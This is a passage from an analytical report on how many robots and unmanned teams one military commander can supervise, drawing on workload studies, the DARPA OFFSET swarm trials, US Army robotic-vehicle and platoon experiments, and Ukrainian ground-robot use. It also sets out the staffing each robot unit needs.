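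Adding officers shortens the queue but uses more people. In contact, each of nine teams under one commander would wait about five minutes. If three officers took three teams each and the commander supervised the officers, the average wait would fall to 0.6 minutes, and the nine teams would need four people instead of one. The hierarchy allows a larger force to fight under one commander, but only the software levels below the officers can increase the number of teams each person can handle.

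### Errors that reach the whole group

If a commander enters one wrong grid reference in a group order, every team in the group goes to the wrong place, whereas the same mistake in an individual order misdirects only one team. Group orders also move several kinds of work to software, where a mistake could affect many robots at once.

| Work that moves to the software | How an error could spread |
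|---|---|
| Dividing an area among the teams | A gap between two regions leaves a street unsearched, although every team reports that its own region is clear |
| Choosing routes | The shared map does not include a new ditch, and every vehicle drives up to it |
| Keeping vehicles apart | The sensors mistake smoke for an obstacle, and the whole assault stops in the open |
| Sending vehicles back for fuel | The software underestimates the remaining range, and half the group leaves during the attack |

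The commander could catch some of these errors by looking at the planned routes before approving the order, but carefully checking 30 routes could use up most of the time the group order saved. The software could instead send one vehicle ahead to test the route, as the RACER team did at Fort Knox, but the rest of the group would have to wait for it.

Robots that share an error also tend to need help at the same time, as they would in an ambush. If 30 teams stopped at the same ditch and the commander spent a minute finding each one a detour, the last team would wait 29 minutes before the commander got to it. One new order to the whole group might get them all moving within a minute, but only if the commander realised that the 30 alarms had the same cause.

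## What experiments show about workload and attention

Whether a commander realises that 30 alarms come from one ditch depends partly on what else he or she is dealing with. Psychologists define workload as the mental demand of a task relative to a person's capacity, so six teams that a rested lieutenant can manage easily may overload an exhausted one. They define situation awareness as perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. A low workload does not guarantee good situation awareness, because a commander may feel less busy after forgetting about one of the teams.

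### How researchers measure workload and awareness

The simplest way to measure workload is to ask people about it. In the best-known questionnaire, NASA-TLX (Task Load Index), people rate a task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, as well as their own effort, frustration and performance. They fill it in after the task, so one set of ratings may have to cover both two quiet hours and four frantic minutes. Researchers can instead ask for quick ratings during the task, but people may be too busy to answer at the moments that matter most.

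Sensors can measure workload without interrupting anyone, but heart rate and breathing change with fear, tiredness and climbing stairs as well as with mental effort. They also lag behind events. *Robust Speech-Workload Estimation for Intelligent Human-Robot Systems* (Fortune, Adams and Heard, 2025) describes a laboratory test of workload software that held each workload level for five minutes, longer than an ambush might last, to give people's bodies time to respond.

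Speech gives a faster signal. Software written by Fortune and colleagues measures the speaker's pace, loudness and pitch over five seconds of sound and estimates how much effort the talking takes. This estimate is correctly zero when nobody is speaking, but a commander may go quiet because he or she is thinking hard, so the software needs to be used with other measures of workload.

Eye trackers record where people look and for how long, but a person can look straight at a warning without noticing it, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. To test understanding, researchers can pause a simulation, blank the screens and ask where each team is, what it is doing and which one will need help next. They can check the answers against the simulator's data, so this method can reveal mistakes that people do not know they have made. But researchers cannot pause a field exercise with 80 drones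 in the air, and each question gives participants a hint about what to watch for next time.

### The swarm commander at Fort Campbell

Early evidence on supervising many robots came largely from simulators. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, found that an experienced operator could supervise up to 15 drones with moderate automation, but could manage the missions and sensors of only three. Teams generally did better than one person with the same number of drones. One person did better when the tasks were similar or the areas overlapped, because a team then had to spend effort coordinating.

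DARPA's OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme tested much larger groups of real robots outdoors. Its field exercises took place at US Army training towns and ended at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Two teams took part. One had the RISE system that Taranta and colleagues built, and the other, led by Raytheon BBN, fitted its commanders with sensors. Adams, Hamell and Walker, who all worked for organizations in the Raytheon BBN team, answer "Yes!" to the question in the title of their 2023 paper, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*

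The robots were small commercial models, four kinds of drone and one kind of ground vehicle, costing about $750 to $3,900 each. The drones' batteries lasted 10 to 20 minutes. Printed square codes around the town represented enemies, civilians, bombs and pieces of intelligence. Some codes had radio beacons that could "neutralize" a robot that came too close, forcing it to stop its task. A neutralized drone flew back to the launch area, and a neutralized ground robot drove to a "medic" if the swarm had already found one.

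The commander worked on the upper floor of a concrete-block building, out of sight of the robots, and wore a virtual-reality headset. It showed a three-dimensional model of the town, much like the model a lieutenant uses to explain an attack. The commander used one hand controller to turn, move or enlarge the model, and the other to select robots, buildings and enemies. Symbols showed each robot's battery level and current task, and whether its information was up to date. Rings around the enemies marked the range within which they could neutralize a robot.

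Before each mission, the team wrote a plan in phases, and the commander decided when to start each phase. The commander could also choose a stored tactic, such as surveying the outside of a building, and let the software assign nearby robots with the right equipment. Picking the robots by hand gave more control but took longer. A synthetic voice announced when a tactic had failed.

### How often the commanders were overloaded

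Data from a chest strap, a microphone and a noise meter were used to estimate workload every five seconds, on a scale from 0 to 100. Scores of 60 or more counted as overload, and scores of 25 or less as underload, meaning too little to do. Over 12 shifts, 377 of the 12,181 usable estimates (3.1 per cent) showed overload, which is about half an hour in 17 hours, and none showed underload. Adams and colleagues give the overload figure as 3.19 per cent, which is the ratio of overloaded estimates to normal ones. Adams says in Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* that the commanders crossed the overload threshold "frequently, but just for a few minutes at a time".

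On 16 November, one commander controlled 91 real robots while official visitors watched. In the 35 minutes before most of the visitors left, 16 per cent of the workload estimates showed overload, compared with under 5 per cent afterwards. Workload peaked seven minutes into the mission, when the commander was trying to work out which drones were still stuck above the launch area and whether those coming back had finished their tasks or been neutralized.

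The programme aimed to launch 250 vehicles from a limited space, which was a known difficulty. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown, 2023) describes adjustments made before the exercise to stop the vehicles from blocking one another. The commander would normally have given the stuck drones time to find their own way out, but started issuing new orders sooner because visitors were watching.

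The longest overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, on 17 November. The radio network had been failing since the start of the shift, and the commander was creating orders by hand for simulated robots while the team tried to get the system working. Later in the same shift, some of the older drones began to crash in the strongest gusts the team had yet flown in. For several minutes the commander could not order the rest back, because the display was not receiving their positions.

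The number of robots explains little about which shifts were hardest, as a comparison of six of them shows.

| Shift | Robots available | Estimates showing overload |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 13:00 | 80 simulated | 0.9% |
| 11 November, 15:00 | 26 simulated | 9.5% |
| 14 November | About 90 real, plus simulated ones | 0.5% |
| 16 November | 91 real, later joined by 30 simulated | 7.7% |
| 17 November, 12:00 | Up to 125 simulated, then 81 real and 30 simulated | 6.1% |
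| 18 November, 13:30, with two commanders | 140 real and 50 simulated | 0% for the one commander measured |

The same person commanded both shifts on 11 November, and had about ten times the rate of overload in the shift with a third as many robots. The commander's tasks seem to have mattered more than the number of robots. In interviews after the exercise, both commanders said that picking individual robots increased their workload. One felt "red lined" when unable to rely on the software to choose them. In an early shift with both real and simulated drones, the software assigned drones without distinguishing between the two, so the commander had to pick out the simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could launch a real drone near the safety crew.

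Another cause was conversation with colleagues outside the headset. Both commanders found it demanding, especially with one colleague who kept switching between asking for information and asking for new tasks. A lieutenant commanding robot teams would get the same mix of requests from a captain over the radio.

The 3.1 per cent is a rough figure. An eye tracker would not fit under the headset, so the researchers estimated visual workload, probably a large part of the job, from a model of someone supervising a single large drone. The noise meter malfunctioned on every shift, and they filled the gaps with random values based on the readings they had. Stress also distorted the estimates. At 10:43 on 16 November, the software put physical workload above 60, although the commander was not moving enough to justify that score.

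The commanders' own ratings are an unreliable check on the software's workload estimates. Commanders rated their workload about every ten minutes, usually lower than the software did. On 17 November, the commander was distracted and never gave the rating due at 12:40, during a spike in the software's estimates.

### What "one person" and "100 robots" included

Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* publicized the result. On 16 November, the commander sent out 103 different robots over a two-hour shift, up to 30 of them simulated, but many were on the ground at any given moment. On 17 November, more than 100 robots had tasks at the same time, but all of them were simulated. Simulated robots could not block one another and always carried out their tasks. The largest group, of 190 robots, had two commanders, who sent out 110 between them.

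Only the "one person" gave orders to the swarm, but safety spotters watched the robots in the field, other team members changed batteries, and someone ran the software that passed on the orders. A person with a radio device also walked through the launch area to revive neutralized drones once enough of them had landed to make that safe.

For junior command, the most important helper was a team member who told the commander which plan and tactics to use, such as surveying a particular building in the north-west corner of the town. The commander checked these instructions, carried them out and added his or her own tactics. The trials therefore provide more evidence on whether one person can direct a large swarm than on whether that person can also decide, alone, what the swarm should do next, and a lieutenant has to do both.

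Both commanders had also helped develop the system. They had been on the team for four years and used the interface for three to eight hours a week. Even a well-trained lieutenant would probably have less practice, and would be in more danger than these commanders, who most feared failing in front of visitors.

The printed codes also made the work easier. A correctly read code identified exactly what the robot had found, whereas a robot looking at a real person might mistake a shovel for a rifle. Adams and colleagues expect that more false identifications would increase the workload, as would live video from even a few robots. The team had tried video in earlier exercises and found it little use outdoors, because the pictures were poor and the robots were often out of contact. A commander who had to look at an image before approving each shot, as the operators at Fort Knox did, would have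 a harder job than the commanders at Fort Campbell.

The shift with two commanders fits Porat and colleagues' earlier findings on teams. Each commander took half of the team's area. One reported a lower workload as a result, but the other reported a higher one, because of the extra talking and because it was hard to tell whose orders had caused something near the boundary. Two lieutenants sharing a swarm would probably do best with a clear boundary between their areas and few reasons to cross it.

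### When robots join or leave

The number of robots under a commander will change during a fight, as some break down and others arrive. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested whether the change itself affects workload. They recruited 34 people online and showed them seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours flying across a map. Partway through each clip, one drone vanished. Participants reported its colour and rated their workload from one to seven.

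Sixteen of the participants saw between four and 20 drones, with the number staying the same or changing by two from one clip to the next. Compared with clips where the number had stayed the same, they tended to rate clips with the same number of drones as easier if it had just risen and harder if it had just fallen. Some of the strain of the larger swarm therefore seemed to remain after a small reduction. Their accuracy hardly changed.

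The other 18 saw between eight and 24 drones, with changes of up to 16. Changes of four had similar effects on workload, though less clearly for reductions. With changes of eight or more, the differences in workload disappeared, but accuracy fell after an increase and improved after a decrease. Hunt and colleagues think a big change shocks people into a mental reset. They had predicted that larger changes would move workload further from its usual level, but the differences shrank, so this explanation needs more evidence. They also compare averages without testing whether chance could explain such small effects.

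If the results hold up, they matter most when a commander gains or loses several teams. An officer who takes over a wounded colleague's robots gets them all at once, which is when accuracy suffered. Handing them over a few at a time would strain the officer less, if combat allowed time for it. An officer who keeps losing single robots may stay more strained than would be expected from the number left. But the participants only had to watch, and software can usually report a missing drone. Hunt and colleagues say that real operators would spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems, which the experiment did not include.

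### Commanding three operators instead of nine aircraft

An officer over several unmanned teams might command the people or software in charge of each team rather than the robots themselves. Researchers at Texas A&M University have simulated a job like this. The participant plays a mission commander who has to get a political convoy through hostile territory. Three simulated operators, each with three partly autonomous drones, search for enemy missiles near the route, and a strike team attacks the ones they find.

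The commander follows all of this on three 70-inch screens and gives orders on a fourth, built into a table. He or she can stop the convoy, change its route, send drones to another area or request help from a radar plane. If the drones take more than 30 seconds to identify a threat, the commander can identify it for them. Twice in each mission, the experimenters take the commander away to solve map problems, then bring him or her back just when the convoy needs a decision.

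Someone who controls drones directly has to notice when one of them needs an order. The mission commander does not fly the drones but has to realise, when a missile destroys one, that nobody is now searching part of the road, judge whether that part matters, and move other drones there before the convoy arrives. The loss of one drone may be unimportant or may threaten the whole mission, depending on where the convoy is.

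The number of aircraft is therefore a poor guide to how hard the job is. The fan-out formulas assume that teams do not depend on one another, but here the difficult decisions arise because they do. Moving drones to close a gap in one operator's area opens a gap in another's. A captain with three platoons has the same problem. The simulated operators were easier to command than lieutenants, though, because they did not get tired or put off reporting a mistake.

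The researchers used this simulation to test a remedy for lapses of attention. An eye tracker follows the commander's gaze on the main map. If the commander misses an important event, such as the destruction of a drone, the software draws attention to it with a message, a change of colour or a blinking red box. The software shows no alert if the commander is already looking in the right place.

*Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) compared these visual cues with no cues in 25 participants, mostly students in military training. *Attention Dynamics and Adaptive Decision Support in C5ISR* (Jei, Armstrong and Sasangohar, 2026) tested 35 people with similar backgrounds and compared visual cues alone with visual cues plus a beep and a spoken message. (C5ISR is a US military abbreviation covering command, communications and intelligence.) Every participant did one mission under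 each condition. Scores ran from 0 to 100 and depended mainly on how much damage the convoy suffered and how quickly it got through.

### How a commander's attention fails

A commander may concentrate on one team and forget the rest, which psychologists call tunnelling. In the experiment with sound, participants whose eyes kept following the same long path around the map scored lower than those who returned to important places fairly often but varied their route. Rigid scanning may cause mistakes, or people who are already in trouble may keep looking at the source of it. The experiment without sound offers some support for the second explanation. Participants spent longer looking at the convoy's health bar when they had no cues, and Jei and colleagues think this may have been because the convoy was taking more damage.

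People also easily miss changes on a screen they are not looking at, or changes that happen during a brief interruption. Participants with visual cues noticed only 46 per cent of major events before the software prompted them, even though these events changed something on the screen. When a team loses its radio link, the screen may not change at all. The team's symbol stays at its last known position, so a robot that an enemy has destroyed can look just like one that is waiting for orders.

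The OFFSET commanders had a form of this problem when an overloaded network delayed the robots' reported positions by half a minute or more. One commander described giving orders in that state as "flying blind". Showing the age of each report would help, but only if the commander looked at it.

Too little work can also be harmful, because people with nothing to do stop paying attention. None of these trials tested this properly. The lowest workload estimate at Fort Campbell was 28.7, just above the underload threshold, and shifts were busy and lasted at most three and a half hours. Even the easy condition in the laboratory test by Fortune and colleagues gave participants a gauge or button to reset every minute, and it lasted no more than 15 minutes at a time. A lieutenant whose robots guard a road overnight might have nothing to do for six hours and then need to react within seconds. An army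 that chose its number of teams from trials of busy periods would not know whether the lieutenant could stay alert through such a night.

Returning to a task also takes time. In the experiment without sound, participants returning from an interruption typically took four or five seconds to make a simple decision, such as stopping the convoy before it entered a missile's range. Decisions with several options took seven to 11 seconds, and many people needed much longer. These delays are short for a convoy still some way from danger, but a commander with six teams in contact might switch between them dozens of times in a battle. The times also measure only how soon people decided, and a commander who decides before noticing what changed may decide badly.

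### Whether attention cues help

Visual cues improved scores overall, but the gain appeared only among participants who did the mission without cues first. Those who had the cues first scored about the same both times. The cues may have helped everyone, with practice accounting for the difference. If practice and cues each added ten points, someone who got the cues in the second mission would improve by 20 points, while someone who got them in the first would lose ten points without the cues and gain ten from practice. The cues may instead help only people who already know the job. Jei and colleagues recommend giving the two conditions to separate groups, which would settle the question.

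The cues were unobtrusive enough that 88 per cent of participants said they had not noticed them. This should reassure designers who worry about annoying a busy officer, but it also leaves some doubt about how the cues worked.

Adding sound raised scores by a further 8.8 points after allowing for differences in eye movements, a result that was only just statistically significant. With sound, participants also noticed 64 per cent of the major events before any prompt, compared with 46 per cent without it. Jei and colleagues suggest that the occasional beep kept people more alert, though they did not measure alertness. Sound also helps in a room with four screens because people can hear it while facing the wrong way.

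Noticing more events did not lead participants to act faster. The software prompted those who had missed an event and those who had seen it but done nothing, and it gave about as many prompts with sound as without. Visual cues did not speed up decisions after an interruption. Even with sound, participants missed more than a third of major events until the software pointed them out. An army could reasonably use such cues to make one officer's supervision of three teams safer, but these results do not justify giving that officer a fourth team.

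The cues would also be less reliable in a real battle. The simulation software registers immediately when a missile destroys a drone. In the field, software would have to infer the loss from a missing signal, and jamming could cut off a dozen working robots at once. The commander would then hear 12 beeps for one cause, much like the alarms at the ditch. Grouping alarms by likely cause might help more than making each one louder, but neither experiment tested that.

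Jei and colleagues propose that software should recommend a response as well as point out the event. This might shorten the time between noticing and acting, because the commander would only have to approve a plan. It would also risk automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking. A fair test would include some wrong recommendations, such as sending the convoy on a detour through an unsearched valley, and count how many commanders approved them.

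## How many people a robot unit needs

The convoy commander in the Texas A&M simulation gave orders to three simulated operators, who ran nine drones between them. A real unit like that would need the three operators, plus people to drive them, repair the drones and guard their workplace. Fan-out measures only how much one person can direct, so it doesn't count these people. The staffing ratio is the number of people in the unit per working robot, so it can be high even if one officer gives all the orders. At Fort Campbell, for instance, the swarm commander also depended on safety spotters and on colleagues who changed batteries.

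US officials have given very different figures for the number of operators alone. In 2021, Ted Maciuba, who helped set the Army's requirements for robots, told an industry conference that each added system took one soldier to control, Military Times reported. *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units* (Lacdan, 2024) reports that Colonel Scott Shaw, who worked on future equipment at Fort Moore in Georgia, put the ratio at two soldiers to one robot in some cases. In Breaking Defense's *Army negotiating contract for autonomy software for robotic initiative* (2025), Lieutenant General Robert Rasch, whose office develops new weapons quickly, spoke of four operators for a single robot. He wanted one operator for four robots, including their weapons and sensors.

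A unit with four robots would need four, eight or 16 operators at these ratios, and one at the ratio Rasch wanted. The rising numbers do not mean that robots became harder to run, because Maciuba was talking largely about small machines such as palm-sized drones and load carriers, and none of the three men listed the jobs he was counting.

### Two soldiers per vehicle in 2020

The Army tried hardest to answer the question with its Robotic Combat Vehicle, an armed scout and escort for armoured units. In the summer of 2020, soldiers of the 4th Infantry Division tested stand-ins for it at Fort Carson, Colorado. Military Times reported that these were M113 troop carriers converted to remote control, each operated by two soldiers. One drove the robot and the other aimed and fired its gun, both from inside a modified Bradley fighting vehicle.

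The Bradley needed its own crew as well. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes eight soldiers trained to drive and shoot with the robots and four trained to crew two control vehicles. That makes 12 people for four robot crews, or three per crew instead of two. An ordinary Bradley also has a crew of three, so the robots moved people away from the most dangerous position without reducing how many the platoon needed, even before counting its leaders and mechanics.

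The radio link to the robots reached one or two kilometres on flat ground, and less in woods or among buildings, so the people in the control vehicles had to stay close enough for the enemy to find and attack them.

The robot's driver had a harder job than a driver inside a vehicle. Soldiers in a Humvee can feel soft sand under the wheels or a slope that might tip them over, but the remote drivers could not. AFCEA's *Manned-Unmanned Teaming Passes Experimental Muster* quotes a sergeant who wanted a camera that pointed downward on slopes. Crews also asked to hear the surroundings of a parked robot, including any noise the robot made that might reveal its position. The robot could drive itself to a point on the map, but its sensors could not distinguish a shallow puddle from one deep enough to submerge it.

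Soldiers responded by doing much of the work by hand, even after substantial training, so the autonomous software did not save them that labour. On a scale of one to seven, drivers rated the robots' autonomous abilities 1.4 on average. Brewer and colleagues suspect that technical faults and the low speed limit in autonomous mode led to the poor rating. Gunners gave an average of 2.0, although they did not use the self-driving mode, and may have picked up their low opinion from the drivers.

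Two people were usually enough for the shooting itself. Four crews each faced seven sets of targets and reached the qualifying score in 23 of the 28 attempts. The least experienced crew had four of the five failures because it was slow to find and hit targets. In recordings of four runs, better crews talked more about what they could see and hear. A single operator would not need that conversation, but would have to drive and search for targets at the same time, which this trial did not test.

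The control-vehicle crews had little to do during the shooting. Brewer and colleagues suggest that these crews could take over a weapon from the robot crew or provide security. Either would make better use of the third person per robot, as long as the control vehicle did not have to move at the time.

### Why four robots needed a third control vehicle

Soldiers from the 1st Squadron, 7th Cavalry ran a second trial in Texas in 2022. MilitarySpot's *Soldiers Stress Test the Robotic Combat Vehicles* (2022) calls it the largest ground-robot experiment in the Army's history. In July 2024, a troop from the same squadron ran a pilot in which one platoon used two control vehicles to direct four robots on reconnaissance and security missions. Brigadier General Chad Chalfont, head of the Army's Armor School, told Lacdan that the platoon needed a third control vehicle to work effectively and operate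 across different radio nets.

The lieutenant has to talk to the platoon on one net, a group of radios that share a channel, and report to the captain on another. The crews also have to tell each other where their robots are and what the robots have found. With only two vehicles, the people following this traffic were probably also running the robots or sitting beside those who were. Chalfont said the platoon also had to learn better ways of talking among themselves while reporting to the company commander. When the squadron went to the National Training Center in California that September, the platoon had three control vehicles for the same four robots.

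Better self-driving software would not have solved this problem, because much of the extra work was talking, as it was at Fort Campbell. Software could handle a platoon's routine reports, such as each robot's position and fuel level, but the captain will still want to ask the lieutenant what the enemy seems to be doing.

The Army did not publish the number of soldiers in the 2024 platoon. If it staffed its vehicles as at Fort Carson, with two crew in each control vehicle and two operators for each robot, the third control vehicle would have raised the total from 12 people to 14, or 3.5 per robot. The platoon would also have had one more vehicle to fuel, hide and repair, but losing a control vehicle would have disrupted fewer robots.

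### What became of the vehicle programme

The Robotic Combat Vehicle never reached a regular unit. In 2019 the Army planned three sizes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025). The lightest, at up to ten tons, would be cheap enough to lose, and the heaviest, at up to 30 tons, would carry a gun able to destroy any known armoured vehicle. By 2024 the Army had reduced the three sizes to one. It hoped that better navigation software would eventually let one operator control several vehicles, but after an off-road test that June an official said industry was "nowhere near where people think".

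In May 2025 the Army stopped developing the Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) because it objected to paying almost $3 million for each vehicle and depending on a single supplier. The Congressional Research Service interpreted this as a change of direction rather than the end of the effort, but two senior defence officials confirmed a cancellation to Defense Daily (*Army Ends ITEP, FTUAS, RCV Development, HAC-D Seeks Details On Planned Cuts*). Some senators wanted to save what the programme had learned about autonomy. *Senate authorizers still want the Army to buy six RCVs next year* (Minadeo, 2025) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee set aside $19 million for six more vehicles.

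A cheaper successor appeared by August 2025, with a price limit of $650,000 per vehicle, according to IDGA's *From RCV to UGCRV the Army Resets Its Unmanned Ground Strategy* (2026). IDGA organizes defence industry conferences and advertised one on the same page, so the figure needs better support. Shephard Media's *A medium UGV market emerges as the US weighs up its options* reported in November 2026 progress with load carriers and small robots but continued difficulty with larger ones.

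The stated reasons for stopping the programme did not include the number of operators. The programme does show that the Army gave up waiting for software that could drive well enough off-road for a vehicle not to need its own driver.

### The robotics platoon at Fort Moore

An infantry company at Fort Moore started with the soldiers and machines it could get and worked out how to fight with them. Young and Winstead (2025), in *Human-Machine Integration*, describe the resulting platoon, which the Army set up in September 2023 as its first of this kind. It had 18 people, all infantry.

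| Part of the platoon | People | Jobs | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | 4 | Lieutenant, platoon sergeant, a radio operator who also drives, a second driver | None of its own during the trials |
| Air section | 5 | A staff sergeant and four soldiers in a scout team and an attack team | One scout drone, one drone that drops bombs, and loitering munitions (drones that circle and then dive on a target) |
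| Ground section | 9 | A staff sergeant, three gunners who also lead their teams, three vehicle operators, two robot-dog operators | Three armed vehicles, two robot dogs, two small scout drones |

Each armed vehicle again took two people. Each robot-dog operator also had a drone to fly when the dogs were not in use, so at most seven of the nine reusable robots could work at once. Eighteen people for seven robots is about 2.6 people per robot. Twelve of the 18 operated robots, and the other six led, drove or handled the radio.

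At least seven of the platoon's 18 members (39 per cent) were leaders, compared with 12 of the 39 (31 per cent) in a rifle platoon. The platoon was meant to join an infantry battalion as a specialist platoon supporting the rifle companies, so a battalion that kept all its other platoons would have one more lieutenant.

Young and Winstead make that lieutenant responsible for where every robot goes and when it moves. The drones flew in front, the ground robots followed, and the soldiers came last, so the lieutenant had to keep the three from running into one another. The lead rifle platoon often opened fire before the robots could meet the enemy. A lieutenant has the same timing problem with supporting fire in an ordinary attack, but here the soldiers who acted too soon belonged to another platoon, so the lieutenant would have had to sort it out with that platoon's leader or with the captain.

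The sergeant leading the ground section directed the robots' machine guns much as a weapons squad leader directs human gunners, setting the rate of fire and keeping it continuous. When a rifle platoon had to clear a building, the robot-dog operators went in with its lead squad, so they were no safer than the riflemen. They told the soldiers what was behind a wall or up the stairs.

The platoon also had new duties. It had to plan its radio frequencies so that its own machines did not jam each other, keep drones out of the way of aircraft and shells, and make sure batteries were charged when the captain wanted the robots. The ground robots could not go far from their operators unless a drone relayed the signal. Young and Winstead would have liked a drone just for that, but it would probably have needed somebody to fly it.

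Learning to use the equipment was the easy part. Soldiers became proficient with all of it in about a week and could troubleshoot it after two, with help from the manufacturers' representatives and Army engineers. They then practised against opponents who could act freely, and finished at the National Training Center.

Young and Winstead report "tremendous success" for the air section, which destroyed whole platoons in exercises before any soldier fired. They wrote for the Army's own infantry magazine and gave no scores or losses, so it is hard to know how often this happened or how much the unit lost in doing it. They are more cautious about the ground robots, which drew fire away from soldiers but still needed to be tougher, better powered and easier to control at a distance. They say 18 people was the smallest number the Army thought would work, given the people and equipment available.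 That is a sensible starting point for planning, though nobody seems to have tested 15 or 25.

### Thirteen soldiers in a simulation

The Army Research Laboratory study of 30 September 2026 offers a little evidence on how a larger crew copes. Over two weeks, 13 soldiers ran a simulated formation of vehicles, drones and an aircraft. They coordinated well and rated their workload as stable even as the missions became more complex, according to Military Times.

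The stable ratings are encouraging, because the simulated enemy was fighting back and people who share drones can disagree over how to use them. But soldiers' own ratings can miss an overload, as they did at Fort Campbell, and practice may have made the later missions feel easier than they were. The article also does not divide the 13 among the vehicles, the aircraft and the drones, so readers cannot work out how many people each robot took, or whether one operator did most of the work while the average stayed level.

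The result supports a well-staffed formation more than a lean one. Workload may have stayed stable on harder missions because 13 people could share the extra work, but an army short of soldiers would want to use fewer people. A more useful experiment would run the same missions with 13, ten and seven people to see where performance fell. It would also need real vehicles, because simulated robots don't have breakdowns such as a track coming off at night.

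### What the trials counted

Put side by side, the trials are hard to compare because each counted different jobs.

| Trial | Robots | People | Control vehicles | Tasks counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Carson, 2020 | Vehicles for four robot crews | 12 | 2 | Driving and shooting with the robots, crewing the control vehicles |
| Cavalry pilot, July 2024 | 4 vehicles | Not published | 2 | Reconnaissance and security, with no breakdown by job |
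| National Training Center, September 2024 | 4 vehicles | Not published | 3 | No breakdown by job |
| Fort Moore platoon, 2023–24 | 3 armed vehicles, 2 robot dogs, 4 drones, loitering munitions | 18 | None (operators used light trucks) | Leading, driving, radio, operating and shooting |
| Army Research Laboratory simulation, 2026 | 2 vehicles and shared drones, plus an aircraft | 13 | 1 | Operating the formation, with no breakdown by job |

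No row in the table lists a mechanic or a guard separately, although both jobs existed. At Fort Moore, the manufacturers' representatives helped with the equipment, and at any trial on an American base, someone outside the unit keeps strangers away from the vehicles. In war, the unit has to do both jobs itself or borrow people from another unit.

The 2nd Cavalry Regiment now has an entire Robotics and Advanced Manufacturing Platoon to support its drones, with a vehicle and trailer for repairing and producing them, according to Defense Daily's *Army Manufacturing Platoon Expanded Drone Support In Recent Flytrap Event*. The regiment took the idea from Ukraine, where armies use small drones by the thousand. A count of drone pilots would leave out the platoon's soldiers, although the pilots would soon run out of drones without them.

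Guarding the unit is difficult because a soldier looking through a robot's camera cannot also watch the area around the truck. Drivers and control-vehicle crews can do some of the guarding, but not while the unit is moving, which may be when it is easiest to ambush.

Operating around the clock adds more people than any of these jobs. The trials ran for hours, but a platoon in a defensive position may have to keep its robots working day and night. Suppose four armed robots must stay on watch for 24 hours and everyone works 12-hour shifts. The left-hand column below uses the crews from Fort Carson and the three control vehicles from 2024, and the right-hand column uses Rasch's target. The numbers of leaders, mechanics and guards are assumptions.

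| Job | Two operators per robot | One operator for four robots |
|---|---|---|
| Operators, two shifts | 16 | 2 |
| Control-vehicle crews, two shifts | 12 (three vehicles) | 4 (one vehicle) |
| Lieutenant and platoon sergeant | 2 | 2 |
| Mechanics | 2 | 2 |
| Guards, two on duty at a time | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 36 | 14 |
| People per robot | 9 | 3.5 |

Better software cuts the number of operators by 88 per cent but the size of the platoon by only 61 per cent, because more than half of the people in the smaller platoon are leaders, mechanics and guards, whom the software does not replace. A platoon that shut down its robots at night would need far fewer people, and so would one whose control-vehicle crews stood guard. The 14-person platoon also has no spare operator. If the one operator is ill or busy with an ambushed robot, the other three robots have to wait.

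A unit of 36 people and four robots has almost as many people as a 39-person rifle platoon. An army might still prefer it, because people some distance behind the robots are likely to suffer fewer deaths than people advancing on foot towards a machine gun. But it would be a mistake to promise the finance ministry a smaller army based on these numbers.

### The platoons planned for 2027

The Army wants to turn these experiments into regular units called Human Machine Integrated Formations. Defense Daily's *Army Aims To Have First Human-Machine Integrated Formation Platoons In FY '27* gives the target as around fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. Breaking Defense reports two planned versions, one for armoured units and one for infantry, each with ground robots, drones and a control vehicle.

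The first step was to equip two platoons with ground robots that the Army already owned. The Army had spent years writing its own self-driving software, but delays and doubts about its performance led Rasch's office to look for a commercial replacement in 2025. Defense Daily's *AV Tapped As Lead Software Integrator For Army's Human-Machine Integrated Formation Effort* reported that the Army also chose AeroVironment to supply the software for planning missions and directing the robots.

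Soldiers were then due to take the two platoons of robots to the National Training Center between October and December 2026. It is unclear whether that exercise has taken place. For now, the human-machine platoons are a plan with a date, some equipment and a software supplier. The Army has not said publicly how many people each platoon will have. Rasch hopes the new software will allow one operator for every four robots. Observers at the exercise could easily test this by recording who used which controls and who else had to help.

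The Army is preparing people to lead such units. In February 2026 it began a three-week course at Fort Benning, formerly Fort Moore. Murnin (2026), in *Fort Benning trains Army leaders to integrate robotic and autonomous systems*, reports that the course takes officers from first lieutenant to major and sergeants senior enough to serve as platoon sergeants. Students plan a company's attack and defence with robots attached, against an instructor who plays the enemy, and study radio frequencies, weather and ethics. The course suggests that the Army does not expect to abolish its lieutenants in 2027. Squad leaders, who would have robots closest to them, are too junior to attend.

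### Lyptsi and the operators behind the robots

Ukraine uses ground robots in battle on a far larger scale than any American trial. Croxton (2026) points out in *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots* that many of the American machines are also more complicated than the expendable ones Ukraine buys. A unit with simple, expendable robots should need fewer mechanics, because it can replace the robots instead of repairing them, but it may still need just as many operators.

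Ukraine's 13th National Guard Brigade still needed human operators for its unmanned attack near Lyptsi in December 2024. Ryan (2026), a retired Australian general who has followed Ukraine's ground robots closely, writes that the brigade used dozens of ground vehicles, along with small attack drones that pilots steer by video. Some of the vehicles kept watch, some cleared mines and others fired machine guns. Ryan does not count the attack as fully autonomous because people operated all of them.

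Neither Ryan nor Petraeus and Flanagan say where the officer in charge sat or how many operators each robot had. The total number of people was probably not small, and could easily have been larger than a rifle platoon, even though no soldiers took part in the assault itself. If there were 30 ground vehicles with one operator each, the attack would have needed 30 people before counting any drone pilots, mechanics or the crews who brought the vehicles forward. If the armed vehicles each had a driver and a gunner, as in the American trials, it would have needed more.

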